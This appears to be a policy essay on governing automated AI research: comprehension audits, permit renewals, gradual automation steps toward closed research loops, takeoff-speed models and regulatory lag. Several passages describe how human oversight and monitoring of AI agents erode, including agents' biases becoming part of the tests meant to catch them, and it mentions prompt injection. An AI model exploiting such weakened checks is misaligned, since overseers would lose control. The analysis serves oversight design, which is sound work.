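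The other objection applies to both. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If so, honest reviewers would refuse every such model, and the checkpoint would work as a ban. Westover expects commercial pressure to lead reviewers instead to accept weak arguments and give dangerous work a "stamp of approval". This seems quite likely if reviewers believe they must eventually approve a model. A law could make indefinite refusal a normal outcome, and officials could publish examples of safety cases that would fail.

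OpenAI's public proposals don't go that far. The international standards it proposed in September would not automatically create licensing, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Its leaders' later plan for capability thresholds would start with a check on how well people can monitor the model. A regulator would most need to know the threshold and how to pass the check, but the plan leaves both open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

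### When approval is only a signature

People can keep approving work after they have stopped understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of this in public AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared code changes from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. In both periods, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. But by June 2026, reviewers wrote only 46% as many comments per line on such changes as in early 2024. For changes with signs of AI use, the figure was 36%.

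Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Reviewers therefore seem to have approved human-written code about as often as before while looking at it less closely. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, because better code needs fewer of them, and public projects may differ from work inside frontier companies. Still, Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

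One proposal is comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for a piece of research. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusions. Agents may have done nearly all the work over hundreds of runs, but the people who directed it and accepted the results must answer for the whole contribution. These people get too little notice to study for the audit, which is a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles a thesis defence. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

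At least one person must be able to answer the questions on each important aspect. The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain the finished model's behavior better than the rest of the field can, so a team could easily pass without knowing what aims training had given the model.

If a team fails, the company must pause development of the contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures, or failures that affect critical systems, suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require the company to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold as if the team had failed. The restrictions also stay in force during an appeal, so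 a company gains nothing by delaying the meeting or the appeal.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a 5% failure rate, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. But if a company had 1,000 contributions in a quarter and a 25% failure rate, there would be about 250 that its staff didn't properly understand, and 17 audits would find only about four of them. The audits could establish that approval had become a formality across the company, but nearly all the faulty approvals would remain in place unless the company stopped work more widely.

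No frontier company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting setup. They admit that if nearly everyone passed, it could mean either that the staff were knowledgeable or that the test was useless. One way to find out would be to include a few people who had spent only a day studying somebody else's project. If the auditors passed them too, the test would be too easy.

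Auditors could also ask whoever signs the permit for a new model which result would have made them refuse. If they couldn't name one, their approval was probably a formality. Past refusals are useful evidence too. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its review before release can stop a finished model. However, Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Refusing a model that customers wanted and that made the company's own research much faster would be a harder test.

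### What happens to expiry dates

Expiry dates are supposed to make someone reconsider a decision, but in other areas of law, renewal has often become routine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act gave the US government new surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It gave the other two a new expiry date, which it extended several times before they lapsed in 2020.

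Under a 1976 law, national emergencies in the United States lapse after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it for more than four decades. By the mid-2020s, roughly half of the emergencies declared under the law were still in force. The law also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for most of that time Congress didn't. In Britain, Parliament passed emergency terrorism powers in 1974 that were meant to last six months. It renewed or replaced them until 2000, when it passed a permanent law.

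Texas has had somewhat better results with its public agencies. Most face abolition on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless the legislature votes to continue them. Before the vote, a permanent staff investigates each agency, publishes its findings and holds public hearings. In several hundred reviews since the late 1970s, the state has abolished around 40 agencies and merged about 50 more. Most agencies survive, but many have to accept changes in return.

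These cases are too few and too well known to give a general renewal rate, but they suggest that renewal becomes routine when stopping would be disruptive and nobody has the job of arguing for stopping. Many American sanctions, for example, depend on emergency declarations, so letting a declaration lapse would also end the sanctions that depend on it. Refusing to renew an AI company's permit could be similarly disruptive if its whole research programme depended on that permit. The permit should therefore expire at a natural break, such as the end of a training run, and the company should have to show beforehand that it could continue with an older model.

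Reviewers could also examine renewals more carefully if there were fewer permits. If a company held 200 permits that each lasted 90 days, reviewers would face about 800 renewals a year, or more than three every working day, and would soon start copying the previous decision. With five permits, they would have only about 20 renewals a year. Deciding on each permit separately would also help, because a reviewer who has to renew a whole package will tend to accept its worst part to keep the rest.

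A real review also needs new evidence. The company could be required to repeat the most important tests using methods its agents hadn't seen. Someone with access to the records could write the best case for letting the permit lapse, and the reviewer would answer it in writing. Even if the permitted work had caused no incidents, the permit might still end if its original purpose no longer existed or if better models had made the work more dangerous.

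An expiry date on the law itself has the opposite effect. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, and sales became legal again without a vote. If a ban on closed loops had a similar expiry date, a deadlocked legislature would permit them by failing to act. Putting the date on each permission avoids this. Legislators can still order regular reviews of the ban, which would stay in force until they voted to change it.

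## Small automation steps that add up to a crossing nobody chose

A reviewer who considers permits one at a time can have good reasons to approve each one and still let a company reach a closed loop. Each application might ask for slightly less human involvement than the last, which seems reasonable given what the company already does. Everyone would have refused the final arrangement if the company had proposed it at the start.

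If a company's agents have worked well for two years, people may sensibly allow things they once would have refused. But a series of small steps could also lead to an arrangement that the company's managers or regulator would still reject, even knowing what they know now, if they considered the whole change at once.

### Ten steps to a closed loop

Suppose people at an invented laboratory make 100 decisions between one model generation and the next. Every few months, the laboratory hands ten of these decisions to its agents. Assume also that each human decision gives people an independent 5% chance of noticing a serious hidden fault in the new model. With *n* human decisions left, the chance that someone notices the fault is:

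1 − 0.95^*n*

| Step | Human decisions left | Growth in agents' decisions since the last step | Chance that someone notices the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | None | 99.4% |
| 1 | 90 | From 0 to 10 | 99.0% |
| 2 | 80 | 100% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 70 | 50% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 60 | 33% | 95.4% |
| 5 | 50 | 25% | 92.3% |
| 6 | 40 | 20% | 87.1% |
| 7 | 30 | 17% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 20 | 14% | 64.2% |
| 9 | 10 | 13% | 40.1% |
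| 10 | 0 | 11% | 0% |

Each step hands agents a tenth of the original decisions, but the first five together lower the chance of noticing the fault by about 7 percentage points, while the last one lowers it by 40. If the laboratory reviewed the process halfway through, it would probably conclude that handing over decisions was safe. A manager who tracked the percentage growth in agents' decisions would also find that the final step was the smallest increase.

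A ban on closed loops would prohibit only the tenth step. By then, people would already be more likely to miss the fault than notice it, so another limit would have to apply earlier.

It is unrealistic to assume that all decisions are equally useful. If most of the protection came from a few decisions, such as the safety verdict, the order in which the laboratory gave up decisions would matter more than how many it gave up.

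People may also keep making the decisions while understanding less about them, which a count of decisions would not show. In the research that *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes, people kept their authority, but each decision came to depend on more agent work than one person could inspect closely. The paper warns that researchers could end up as reviewers "who can only say 'yes'". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly predicts that oversight will weaken as companies hand over more abstract tasks, and argues that people could lose control this way even without an intelligence explosion.

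### Vague lines and real causes

Part of the worry resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing all of them does. Similarly, nobody can say which of the ten steps ended "human-led research". But the laboratory could still stop at 60 human decisions, since the vagueness of that term doesn't force it to go on to 50.

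*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery-slope arguments, cites the philosopher Douglas Walton's distinction between sorites arguments and those that rely on precedent or on cause and effect. Anyone who predicts that a company will slide has to explain why one step makes the next more likely.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that *other people* will later make one you oppose. This can happen even when a clear line separates the two decisions, because the others may not want to stop at that line.

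Small steps can add up to a result that most people would have rejected at the start if the first step makes the next one cheaper. In Volokh's example, a city considers putting video cameras on its streets. Of the voters, 20% oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. In each of the last two groups, 30% think cameras cost too much, so plain cameras win with 56% of the vote. Once the city has paid for them, the cost objection disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. Only 42% would have voted for both together at the start. Nobody changed their mind about surveillance, but the people who wanted only plain cameras got the result they liked least.

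AI companies could similarly move to unsupervised agents step by step, without ever deciding to. A company that builds logs, automatic tests and permission systems for supervised agents probably already has much of what it would need to run them unsupervised. It also gains experience managing agents, which makes the next step look less risky.

Some people also prefer either extreme to the middle. An executive might like careful human review best but consider a ten-second approval the worst option, because it slows the work and catches nothing. Once reviews become that superficial, this executive would vote to abolish them. A complicated rule can fail for a similar reason. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* recounts that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech protection, partly because judges found the test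 hard to apply. Companies and inspectors who tire of arguing over what counts as a human decision may also prefer a simpler rule, which could be looser.

Small changes also attract little attention. Volokh observes that voters save their time for big questions and that journalists would rather cover something new than the sixth or seventh step in a series. Anthropic's announcement that Claude led 26% of its AI research made headlines, but a later rise from 61% to 64% might not.

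A company can also lose the people and skills it would need to go back. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that automation could lead companies to employ far fewer researchers, which would leave less labour for oversight and let a few people make major decisions. The researchers who left might have been the ones most likely to object to the next step. Bodkin and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation makes a system harder to oversee, partly because people get out of practice. They believe AI researchers are already losing the ability and the will to take responsibility for model-driven work. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much skill AI researchers have lost.

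A regulator could test for each of these causes, for example by checking whether the cost of each step is falling or whether the staff who used to do a job still could. If none were present, the vagueness of "human-led" would be a reason to define the term more carefully, but not to expect a slide.

### How reviewers get used to exceptions

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to study how reviewers come to accept danger. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets, but the gas sometimes eroded them. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers made repairs that seemed to work, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk. On 28 January 1986, NASA launched *Challenger* at 36°F, although engineers had advised against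 launching below 53°F. It broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it, although she had expected to find managers who broke the rules to keep to a schedule. She used the term "the normalization of deviance" for the process by which people gradually come to treat departures from a safety standard as normal.

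Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount warnings about damage to the shuttle. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. They didn't expect very unusual damage to recur, and they took very common damage as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each decision to fly became a precedent for the next. A formal review before every launch was open to all and meant to be adversarial, but it relied on the project teams for evidence and ended up approving what they had already accepted.

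The same thing could happen with AI agents, and the evidence might be even harder to interpret, because NASA's engineers could examine the O-rings after a flight, while a hidden fault in a model may leave nothing obvious to examine. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that an AI system will read. Companies may get used to running systems with this weakness because no famous disaster has resulted.

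*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar patterns at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Over several months, staff might grant agents more permission exceptions, delete monitoring rules that had never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of code grows. Each change would be reasonable by itself. But convenience and trust in the agents push all of them in the same direction, so several safeguards meant to back each other up could weaken together.

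Carlucci and colleagues also describe how the standard of comparison can change. Agents write code, tests and documentation, and reviewers then use these to judge whether the agents' later work looks normal. If the agents had a consistent bias, it would become part of the tests meant to catch it. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's internal data and did not confirm that these patterns occur in practice.

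Asking for approval more often may weaken oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by rule of thumb. It suggests deliberately making approval somewhat harder so that reviewers have to think. It also warns against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame, which would not give the company better control.

### Whether AI companies are sliding

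Some evidence suggests that small automation steps are adding up. Claude's share of the lead work at Anthropic has risen steeply, and reviewers of public AI projects comment less on the changes they approve. Toner and colleagues expect competition to make companies automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects on oversight. Toner and colleagues also describe full automation as the possible end of a steady rise in AI's share of the work, although the experts at their workshop disagreed about whether progress would stall before then.

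There is also evidence that gradual automation does not go unnoticed. Anthropic has published its figures, so outsiders know roughly where it stands. People still set research priorities at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can go back, at least temporarily.

These reversals are less reassuring than they look, because most of them followed a break-in, an escape or a failed test. NASA also stopped flying when it found an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it kept flying despite ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. It would be more reassuring if a company took decisions back from its agents because human involvement had fallen too far, without waiting for an accident.

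Published figures can also mislead if the method of measurement changes. If Anthropic used a newer Claude model to rate its work for each report, differences between the models could hide changes in the work. Anthropic could avoid this by having the same model rate a sample of old and new records together.

A developer might close the loop deliberately. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That wouldn't necessarily be a closed loop, since people could still decide what to do with its results. But if OpenAI later chose to remove people from those decisions, better monitoring of small steps would not have prevented it. A new model might also be good enough to take over several kinds of decision at once, which would reduce the ten steps to two or three.

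### Ways to stop the slide

A fixed baseline would prevent the company from comparing each step only with the previous one. On a set date, the company would list the 100 decisions people make, who makes them and what evidence they see. Every later application would show the total change since that date.

NASA's experience suggests that having a baseline isn't enough. After *Challenger*, the agency reviewed every problem on its list of critical items and recorded all anomalies. It still lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after insulating foam damaged the wing. Engineers had classed damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance problem before the first shuttle flew, so the error was in the original baseline. NASA's safety offices also still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. An outside body should therefore approve the baseline for AI research,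 and companies should not be able to reset it whenever their practices change.

A budget for cumulative change would limit how far the laboratory could move from its baseline. The laboratory might be allowed to hand over up to 30 of its original 100 decisions with ordinary approvals. Step four would exceed the budget, so someone would have to approve the whole arrangement while the chance of noticing the fault was still 97%. If the budget renewed every year, however, the laboratory could have handed over all 100 decisions in the fourth year. The most important decisions should also count for more. For example, letting agents decide whether a new model may work on its successor could use the entire budget.

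A rule could instead limit each step to a tenth of the decisions that *remain*. After ten steps, the laboratory would still have 37 human decisions, and once it had nine left, it couldn't hand over any more. The rule would automatically keep those nine with humans, though they might not be the most useful ones to keep.

No AI company appears to use a budget of this kind. The nearest published idea may be Carlucci and colleagues' suggestion that auditors see the number and age of all exceptions to agents' permissions. An exception meant to last a week but still in force a year later is good evidence of gradual loosening. They recommend giving auditors the full data in confidence and publishing only totals, because details of weak points could help an attacker.

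Someone should also review the company's whole use of agents at regular intervals, perhaps once per model generation, and decide whether they would approve it if the company were starting from the baseline today. The people who approved the earlier steps are poorly placed to judge this, because they have publicly committed to those choices. Vaughan recommends bringing in outside researchers to study an organisation's habits, and replacing the researchers every year, before they start to share its assumptions. They would need to see the original records. NASA's external safety panel was independent, but it visited rarely and heard only about problems that engineers already considered serious.

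The reviewers also need the power to reverse a step. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' published safety documents name someone who can expand the internal use of a model, but nobody with the authority to reduce it. Companies may have such a person without saying so, and a law could require them to name one.

Companies could rehearse working without agents so that they remain able to go back to it. For one week each quarter, a team might switch off its agents and diagnose a failing training run, or judge a model's safety from raw test results. If agents normally double the team's pace, the team would lose half a week's progress in 13 weeks, or about 4%. The rehearsals should concentrate on decisions that people would need to make in an emergency. If a team failed, the company could not hand over any more decisions in that area to agents until the team passed.

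The remaining option is to choose a line early and defend it. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi decides that five pills would be safe, but after taking them he is less reluctant and thinks five more would be fine, and he eventually becomes a killer. His best plan is to commit himself to a limit before the first pill, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The number five is arbitrary, but the limit works because he chose it beforehand and would lose something he values by breaking it.

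Managers who have relied on agents for several years may judge the next step more leniently than they would have at the start. A company's own promise is weak protection against this because the company can drop it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A law is harder to change. The limit should also be easy to recognise, like the focal points Schelling studied. For example, "a person decides whether each new model may work on its successor" is a much clearer limit than "agents may make 60% of the decisions".

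Even an arbitrary line can hold. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban other unpopular opinions. The 14-day limit on embryo research came under pressure only once it began to restrict scientists' work.

A firm line could also make moderate rules easier to agree on. Volokh argues that gun owners might accept registration more readily if a constitutional right protected them from confiscation. Similarly, people who fear that supervised automation will lead to closed loops might accept more of it if a law clearly prohibited closed loops. Companies have the opposite fear, that a narrow ban would lead to a ban on all automated research. A single law could address both fears by prohibiting closed loops and expressly permitting supervised work.

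## How the expected speed of takeoff bears on the choice

How much supervised work a law on AI autonomy should permit depends partly on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI capability would rise once AI does most AI research. If the rise took ten years, regulators could watch it and tighten the limits as they learned, but if it took ten weeks, a limit that waited for a measurement would probably come too late. A faster expected takeoff is therefore a reason to favor a ban over graduated limits. But the evidence on takeoff speed is weak, and people who agree about the speed can still reasonably want different rules.

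### When each improvement speeds up the next

A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows how progress could speed up or fizzle out with no new chips. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers finish it in three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues but keeps slowing, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of researchers.

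If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. The infinite series adds up to 8 months, at which point the toy model gives infinite progress. Physical limits would slow progress before then, but nobody knows how far off they are.

The general version depends on a number *r*, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software quality then takes longer or shorter than the previous one by a factor of:

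2^(1/*r* − 1)

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next few months look like this:

| Value of *r* | Second, third and fourth doublings | Improvement after five months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41, 55 and 74 days | About 10 times |
| 1 | 30 days each | 32 times |
| 3 | 19, 12 and 7.6 days | Infinite in the model, after 81 days |

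Even a takeoff that later slows can be fast at first. With *r* at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year, which Forethought very roughly compares to today's yearly gain from software and hardware together. A regulator who correctly predicted that progress would slow could still have a difficult first year.

To estimate *r*, researchers compare past improvements in software with the growth in the effort behind them. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. After allowing for types of progress that these figures leave out, Forethought's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. Past researchers also had more chips to experiment with every year, so for a takeoff on fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its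 guess to between 0.5 and 2. Within that range, progress could either slow down or accelerate.

### Limits from compute and from working in parallel

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of compute. If a company had unlimited AI researchers but no extra chips, its progress would depend on how well careful thinking could replace experiments.

Economists often describe this with a number *ρ*, which is negative when one input is a poor replacement for the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives equal weight to researchers and compute. With compute fixed, the fastest possible progress, as a multiple of today's pace, is then:

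2^(1/|*ρ*|)

An estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing gives a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace, and −0.2 gives about 30 times. Forethought thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, because a huge number of AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. The ratio of labour to capital in the manufacturing data also typically varied by only about a factor of two, while the ratio of researchers to compute could rise many thousandfold in a takeoff.

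Forethought tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. It defines this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Regulators should worry about much smaller accelerations too, because even if AI progress sped up at most sixfold, a year's progress at today's pace could take only two months.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from AI companies instead of factories. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they measured how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as chips got cheaper relative to wages. They summarised this as an elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means compute and researchers can largely replace each other, while a value below 1 means a shortage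 of either holds back progress.

Whitfill and Wu analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so a software explosion would be possible as long as ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly. When they adjusted for the growing size of frontier models, which limits how many large experiments a company can run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get so much easier to find as algorithms improved that human researchers could set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

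The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which they later co-wrote, cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change the elasticity, but a ratio that shifted over the years could change it a lot.

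Another constraint is that training a frontier model can take months, which might hold up each generation no matter how many researchers there are. Forethought thinks this would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train its next model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that hires any number of today's engineers. The factory would still not double its productivity within ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Copies of one AI model also tend to share the same biases, so a million of them might pursue many of the same ideas.

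Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks most models of takeoff have left this out. If methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if more slowly still, automation might raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which case is most likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and recording when extra agents stop helping. A government could reasonably ask companies to run this fairly cheap test and report the results.

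### Whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more staff or compute. In their model, it can if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. They set the effect of better algorithms at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and they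 think it is rising.

This suggests that the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would need to be, but the result is sensitive to the growth rates used. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms refers to pretraining, and the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold yearly progress across all of AI development. If we use the tenfold figure and change nothing else, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the feedback is already strong enough. But the threshold could also be higher than 15% if research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

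In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Given that uncertainty, relaxing a limit because 9% is less than 15% would be unwise.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary growth spurts, because AI will probably help much more with some parts of development than with others. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that. A spurt could trigger a limit that turned out to be unnecessary. Progress could also be very fast in algorithms, mathematics and coding without much effect on the rest of the economy, so a government that watched only productivity or employment could miss it.

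Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a similar question using a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

*R* = *χ* × *a* ÷ *σ*

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

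In the basic model, *R* doesn't depend on how fast AI is improving. A company with huge resources can make rapid progress with *R* below 1, and a slower company's *R* can pass 1 before anyone notices any acceleration. A law that takes effect when the speed of progress doubles could therefore restrict the first company and miss the second.

The length of the development cycle, *τ*, limits how fast improvements can build on each other. Their effect can grow at a rate of at most ln(*R*) ÷ *τ*. If *R* is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months. A waiting period that lengthened the cycle to nine months would raise the minimum doubling time to nine months, but *R* would still be 2, so in this model the waiting period would slow the feedback without ending it.

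Burtsev's model also shows a weakness in a ban on closed loops. The share *χ* can be high while people are still heavily involved, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently, so a company could obey the ban and still have an *R* above 1.

Burtsev simulates the time from human-level AI to superintelligence under different strengths of feedback. With no feedback it takes 72 years. With increasingly strong feedback it takes about 53, 12 and 2.7 years, and then just over five months. Burtsev chose these strengths to show what the model can do, and no data yet favour one over another. The simulations therefore support planning for a wide range of speeds rather than for a particular date.

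A group of companies can also have an *R* above 1 while each company's own *R* is below 1, because they learn from one another. In one simulation, companies that shared a lot went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for companies that shared less, even though the companies that shared more put in less effort. A limit based only on each company's own *R* would not account for this.

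### Whether a limit can act in time

Graduated limits work only if regulators can act between the warning and the harm:

time to measure + time to decide + time to stop < time from warning to harm

Suppose AI-led work rises from 1% of a company's research in February to 26% in August, roughly as Anthropic's index showed, and that a 50% share would be dangerous. If measurement takes eleven weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, a decision takes two months, and stopping the work takes two weeks, the total lag is about five months.

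If the share grows in a straight line, it rises by 4.2 percentage points a month. Regulators have to start the process when it reaches:

50 − (5 × 4.2) = 29%

If it grows exponentially, it multiplies by about 1.72 each month, and they have to start at:

50 ÷ 1.72^5 = 3%

On the straight line, the process has to start about three weeks after the August reading. On the exponential curve, the company passed 3% in April and will reach 50% about five weeks after the August reading. Both curves fit the data equally well because there are only two data points.

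A share can't grow exponentially for long, since it can't exceed 100%. An S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, is probably more realistic. It gives a starting point of about 5%, much closer to the exponential result than to the straight-line one.

| Total lag | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five months | 29% | 5% | 3% |
| Two months | 42% | 23% | 17% |
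| One month | 46% | 36% | 29% |

This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that 50% is dangerous, or that danger depends on this share at all. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, but that figure assumes no bottlenecks in the tasks that only people can do. If 13% were the danger point, the August reading would have come too late on all three curves.

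The table shows the value of a shorter lag. With exponential growth and a one-month lag, regulators could wait until 29%, the same point as with linear growth and a five-month lag. Continuous reporting would reduce the time needed for measurement, and a technical block on new jobs would reduce the time needed to stop the work. A default-off permission would remove the two months for a decision from the lag, because the work would stay stopped while officials decided.

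Regulators can also set the trigger much lower than they expect to need. Forethought suggests that companies commit not to let AI speed up software progress beyond a certain rate, perhaps five times its recent pace, without precautions such as strong security and outside approval. Companies would start preparing at a slower pace of progress, to leave a buffer. Forethought also warns that by the time companies notice an acceleration, it might be too late to start adding safeguards.

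People's reactions might also keep AI progress at roughly steady exponential growth, as if *r* were about 1, without anyone planning it. Forethought imagines people putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed Covid restrictions when cases were high and largely dropped them when cases fell. Policymakers could instead aim for steady growth on purpose. But with a five-month lag, they could easily tighten the rules after a spurt had ended and loosen them just as the next one began.

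### When speed does not settle the choice

Someone can expect a very fast takeoff and still oppose a ban because they think nobody could enforce it. Outsiders might never notice a closed loop, so the ban might stop the careful companies and leave the takeoff to a careless one. A person with this view might prefer strict limits on things inspectors can count, such as chips.

Whether chip limits would work depends on how much compute AI research needs, which is disputed. A limit on compute would slow even a secret closed loop if researchers need large experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second analysis. But if careful thinking can replace experiments, as in their first, the loop could keep improving on the chips it already had.

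Someone who expects a slow takeoff might still want a ban now, while no company has a closed loop to give up. In ten years, a closed loop might be worth a fortune and have powerful defenders. An unnecessary ban would also do less damage in a slow takeoff, because the closed loop would barely have sped up research. In a fast takeoff, a ban would prevent more harm but also block much larger benefits, so the choice would depend heavily on how bad the harm could be, as it did in the comparison between a ban and an imperfect reviewer.

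Others might expect progress to be fastest while people are still making the decisions, which Burtsev's model allows for. On that view, a ban on closed loops would apply too late, and an early waiting period or a limit on compute would be more useful despite the fast takeoff.

To choose between a ban and graduated limits, a drafter needs to know the expected speed of takeoff and, just as importantly, whether inspectors could detect a violation, how long officials take to act, and whether the acceleration would come before or after people stopped taking part in AI development.

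### Why two companies might both go ahead

Even people who agree that a closed loop is too dangerous may start one if they think a competitor will. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models this as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who goes ahead gains 1 unit of benefit but causes expected damage *d* to each player. If both go ahead, each suffers 2*d* if the damage adds up, or only *d* if it doesn't, for example because one disaster would already ruin everything.

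| Damage | Both go ahead | Only one goes ahead | What each player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼, adding up | Each gains ½ | That player gains ¾, the other loses ¼ | Goes ahead, and both benefit |
| ¾, adding up | Each loses ½ | That player gains ¼, the other loses ¾ | Goes ahead, and both are worse off |
| 1½, adding up | Each loses 2 | That player loses ½, the other loses 1½ | Holds back |
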